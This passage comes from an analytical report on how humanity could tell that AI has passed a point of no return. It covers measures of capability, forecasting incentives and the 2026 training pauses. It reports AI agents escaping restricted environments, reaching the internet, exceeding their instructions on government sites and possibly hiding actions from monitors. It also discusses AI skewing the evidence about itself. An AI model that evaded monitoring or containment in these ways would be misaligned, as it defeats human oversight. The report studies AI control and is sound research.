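| The loss is irreversible | People could not regain their influence within a stated time, even with a stated effort | Serious attempts that failed, and reasons why others would fail too |
| The new state has arrived | People have no effective influence left | Repeated failures by voters, courts and owners to change what AI-run institutions do |

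The two threshold claims need a measure of AI capability, comparable to temperature for the climate. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI developers agree not to exceed a shared limit on capability until they can monitor their models better. One possible measure he suggested is how well a model predicts the next piece of text. According to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), the prediction error on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki thinks new abilities may appear at 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't know which ones, and he isn't proposing that range as the limit.

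Measured error is a clearly flawed gauge of AI capability. Each developer uses different data, and later training can make a model more capable without changing that error. Even a perfect measure of capability wouldn't show how capable AI can become before people lose control, which probably also depends on their laws and institutions.

To show that self-sustaining change has begun, researchers would have to separate two feedbacks. In one, AI speeds up the development of better AI. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports a finding by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, that Anthropic's models are improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. By the formula used earlier for lost influence, a doubling corresponds to a combined feedback of 0.5, and progress would sustain itself only if that reached 1. (This is a rough reading, because nobody knows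 whether the feedback is so simple.)

The other feedback, described earlier, is between people's influence over the economy and their influence over the state. AI could in principle improve itself rapidly while people kept control, or stop improving while people continued to hand over decisions to it.

### What climate scientists have that AI researchers lack

Climate scientists can test their models against the physics of ice and water and against satellite records. They can also study past episodes, such as the probable collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet in earlier warm periods. Their threshold ranges are wide, but they still include numbers that critics can dispute.

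The case for an AI point of no return has none of these. The economic model in Kulveit's paper on gradual disempowerment illustrates an argument and hasn't been tested against events. Kokotajlo's example, European colonialism, involved people taking power from other people. A panel of experts could write down a threshold range for AI, as the Exeter researchers did for reefs, but those researchers had decades of bleaching records to work from.

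There have been smaller AI incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, in which about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part before people contained them. Researchers can learn from a contained incident which responses work, but not what permanent failure looks like.

### Evidence that AI could alter

AI systems can affect the evidence about AI, whereas melting ice has no effect on the satellites that measure it. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The article doesn't say that any agent did so. But a clean monitoring record is weaker evidence of good behaviour if agents could have kept their actions out of it.

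AI can also influence the people who judge the evidence, and some of them already depend on it for their work. OpenAI used teams of AI agents to test whether its new containment measures would hold. This made sense because agents can try far more attacks than people can, but the test could miss a weakness if the agents were willing to hide it. A panel that relied on AI to summarise the evidence for a declaration would have the same problem.

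Declaring that AI had passed a point of no return could also affect whether the declaration was true. If someone announced that people could no longer stop AI, governments might shut down the data centres, which would show the announcement was wrong, or people might believe it and give up, which could make it true. Climate declarations have a milder version of this problem because they can change emissions, but people's willingness to act is a large part of what a declaration about AI describes.

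### Dependence in conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), from the AI developer Anthropic, is the largest study of how AI affects its users' control over their own lives. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. Several of the researchers work for the company, and Raymond Douglas co-wrote both this study and the paper on gradual disempowerment.

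Researchers looked for conversations that could lead users to believe something false, hand their moral judgements to Claude, or let Claude make decisions that should reflect their own values. In one pattern, Claude wrote dozens of romantic messages for a user, who sent them almost unchanged. The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what a user really values or does next.

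One version of Claude discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A more capable version rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The most common severe problem was the potential to distort a user's beliefs, found in 0.076 percent of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. Signs that users had actually adopted false beliefs appeared in 0.048 percent of conversations, and signs that they had acted against their own values in 0.018 percent. Both figures are probably underestimates, since people who regret following Claude's advice may never go back to tell it.

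Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time. But the scale has only four levels, so Claude could agree that closely and still rate many "moderate" conversations as "severe". If it wrongly rated just one conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for 0.05 of the 0.076 percentage points. The researchers advise against treating the rates as precise.

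They also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The cause is unclear, partly because different people may have started giving ratings. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs up more often than average. This was true even when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, but approval was well below average when they had acted against their own values. People may therefore be poor at reporting that they have come to believe false things, which is a problem for any declaration that relies on asking them.

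This is useful evidence about individuals, but weak evidence about whether humanity is losing control. Sharma and colleagues describe societal disempowerment as more permanent and structural than what they measured. Under their definition, people who lose a skill aren't disempowered unless they need it to see the world accurately or to act on their values. Software development, which made up about 40 percent of use, showed little potential for disempowerment. The study would barely detect the change if a company replaced all its programmers with Claude.

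Outsiders have begun to design their own studies of such data. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes a pilot in which three institutions designed studies of how people use Claude. Stanford and Oxford each received results from about 250,000 ordinary conversations, and METR from about 250,000 coding sessions, all from April and May 2026. Anthropic paid for the analysis, and its lawyers and privacy staff reviewed the plans. The samples excluded business customers, whose dependence on AI matters most for the economy.

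None of these studies tests recovery. To test it, researchers would have to take AI away temporarily and see what people could still do. For example, a hospital could run without AI for a week every year and record which services failed. A steady rise in failures over several years would be better evidence of growing dependence than transcripts.

### What the pauses of 2026 tested

Developers have tested reversal in a limited way by pausing their own work. OpenAI paused development twice in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The first pause followed the attack on Hugging Face in July. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited that attack and early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might have reached its "Critical" level of hacking ability.

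Reports differ about what triggered the second pause, in September. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* linked it to agents that had exceeded their instructions on US government websites. The Straits Times linked it to a research model that had used a configuration error to reach the internet.

Most of these pauses have ended, but a later one at Anthropic has not.

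| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's first pause, from July | Over by September, when OpenAI had training to pause again |
| OpenAI's second pause, from September | Ended on 1 October |
| OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned | OpenAI released a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November |
| Anthropic's delay in training its next model, from November | In force until at least January 2027 |

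The second pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, agents testing the new defences escaped from their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses before it resumed. It had promised to wait until it was confident in its safeguards, but it judged for itself whether it had met that condition. METR and Redwood hadn't verified its fixes for the flaws they had found earlier in the year.

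Anthropic's measures from this period are less well documented. *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (Exame, 2026) reports that the company temporarily suspended some tests that gave its models internet access. Its later delay is better documented. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced on 30 November that the company had put off pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted better security and alignment first. Smaller research runs continue, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026), and Anthropic may extend the delay in January.

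The pauses are evidence against a strong claim that developers have already lost control of AI development. Managers gave an order, and as far as anyone knows, the training stopped. But outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see when it starts. Its author still believes that something was postponed, because Anthropic also disclosed a delay to investors before its stock market listing, and a false statement to them would carry legal risk.

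The pauses were also short. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, a developer that paused for a year would lose its position, and none has tried. Amodei considers a general halt infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. An 11-day pause is very little evidence of whether anyone could manage that.

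Nor can one developer stop the others. OpenAI's second pause began around 20 September, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September.

Above all, a pause in training only stops the pressure from rising. Like an ice sheet, a system past its threshold would keep changing unless the pressure fell. For AI, reducing the pressure would mean taking models away from the companies, hospitals and ministries that already use them. The pauses left those models running, so they didn't test whether a society could do without the models.

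### If the answer is yes, who will say so?

Forecasting sites reward people for correct predictions, which works only if someone can later establish what happened. For a question about an AI point of no return, that may be impossible in the cases that matter, where people have lost control. There might be nobody left who could judge the question, the judges might be afraid to answer, or AI might have persuaded them that all was well.

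This would distort the forecasts long before the event. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 30 percent chance that the point of no return will have passed by a certain date. She also believes that if it has passed, there is only a 20 percent chance that the judges will say so, and that otherwise they will answer "no". The chance of an official "yes" is then 0.3 × 0.2, or 6 percent, so she can expect the best score by forecasting 6 percent. If the question is cancelled instead of being answered wrongly, her best forecast is 0.06/(0.06 + 0.70), or about 8 percent. In either case, readers of the site would see a much smaller risk than the 30 percent she believes in. The prize may also be worth little to her if people no longer control the world.

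If a panel could publicly declare that an AI point of no return had passed and get governments to respond, people would evidently still have some influence, which would cast doubt on the declaration. It could still be right if people were free to speak but could no longer change anything, so the panel would have to test whether people can change outcomes as well as whether they can speak freely.

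### Forecasters who predict each other

Reciprocal scoring lets organisers score forecasts without waiting for the outcome. They divide forecasters into separate groups and reward each person for predicting the median forecast of another group. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains the idea as a Schelling point, an answer that people choose because they expect others to choose it. If forecasters expect the other group to aim for the truth, their best prediction of that group's answer is their own best estimate of the truth.

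Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested this on ten questions whose answers would be known within weeks, such as oil prices and Covid cases. They randomly assigned 1,284 online participants to three groups. One group could win prizes for matching the real outcome, another for matching the forecasts of "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in an earlier tournament (reciprocal scoring), and the third by random draw. On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for rewarding accuracy, −0.52 for reciprocal scoring and −0.34 for random prizes. On a second measure, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than rewarding accuracy but still better than random prizes. The 17 superforecasters who took part did best on the main measure, at −0.87.

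The second experiment is closer to the AI problem because forecasters had to estimate the effects of policies that might never be adopted. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters estimated how many lives each of 13 Covid policies would save in the United States. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. Despite this agreement, the forecasters badly underestimated deaths in both 2020 and 2021. Their median estimate for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual figure was nearly 379,000. They expected about 110,000 deaths in 2021, and there had been almost 317,000 by late September.

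Part of the reason to worry is in the incentives. In a model that Karger and colleagues use, a forecaster cares about being right, with weight α, and about being close to the others, with weight π. Her best forecast is then

f = (α × her own estimate + π × the forecast she expects from others) / (α + π)

If she thinks the others share her view, f is her own estimate. But suppose she puts the chance of an AI point of no return at 20 percent, expects the others to say 2 percent, and gives their view three times as much weight as the truth. She will report 6.5 percent. Karger and colleagues try to prevent this by recruiting people with strong records, who have reason to expect good forecasts from one another. In their Covid tournament, 7 of the 19 people who completed a follow-up survey said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief.

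Secret information is harder to deal with, because a forecaster who knows something the other team doesn't is better off ignoring it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams, because if each of 50 people has a 10 percent chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5 percent. But much of the evidence about AI is confidential. If each person has a 0.1 percent chance of finding a confidential fact, the chance that all 50 miss it is 95 percent.

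*Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022), co-written by Karger's co-author Philip Tetlock, proposes the method for dangers that could destroy humanity, where feedback on accuracy comes slowly if at all. The method would score people on how well they predict others' judgements of distant scenarios and of measures to reduce the risk. This could make forecasters work harder on a question that nobody can settle, but it can't show whether they are right. If both groups consulted the same AI model, they might agree simply because it gave them the same answer.

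### A sample question

Reciprocal scoring works for a question that has no test, but it may be better to choose a question that has one, even if it is much narrower. An example written for this report, not taken from a forecasting site, is "By 30 June 2030, will the US government have lost the power to take the country's most widely used AI model out of service?"

| Element | Rule |
|---|---|
| Human power | The US government can make a developer withdraw an AI model |
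| Test | Between January and April 2030, the government orders the withdrawal of the model with the most US users. Hospitals, payment systems and the electricity grid must keep meeting their legal standards of service |
| Time limit | The model must be off within 30 days and stay off for another 14 |
| Panel | Nine people, appointed by the science academies of nine countries, who have no financial ties to AI companies and don't use AI to reach their verdict |
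| Majority | Seven of the nine must agree on "lost" or "retained"; otherwise the verdict is "undecided" |
| Provisional verdict | By 30 September 2030, with any dissent published |
| If there is no test | The verdict is "untested", and forecasters get their stakes back |
| Review | After a second test, without notice, the panel confirms or changes its verdict by 31 December 2032 |

Like IUCN's "Possibly Extinct" label, the provisional verdict lets the panel raise an alarm without telling people to give up. The "untested" verdict means the panel doesn't have to guess whether a government skipped the test because it was expensive or because the government already knew it would fail.

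In the first invented case, the government issues the order in February 2030 and the developer complies within four days. Two days later, hospitals can no longer schedule operations because they have dismissed the staff who used to do it, so the government cancels the order. The panel votes eight to one for "lost", and the second test fails in the same way. The verdict is right because the government couldn't accept the consequences of using its power, even though it had the legal authority and the developer's cooperation. This still wouldn't establish a point of no return, since hospitals could hire and train new staff over the following years.

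In the second case, the developer switches the model off within ten days and essential services carry on. The panel votes unanimously for "retained". But the officials who would have to order a real withdrawal now follow another AI model's advice on every important decision. That second model approved the test as harmless, but it would advise against any lasting withdrawal, and the officials would accept that advice. The government has therefore lost the power to withdraw the model in practice, and the panel is wrong. The second test also gives "retained", because the officials know that it is temporary too.

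The panel could try to detect this by checking how often officials reject the AI's advice. The rate would be hard to interpret, because officials who sensibly follow good advice look much like officials who can no longer refuse bad advice. A forecaster who suspected the truth would still have to predict "retained" to be paid.
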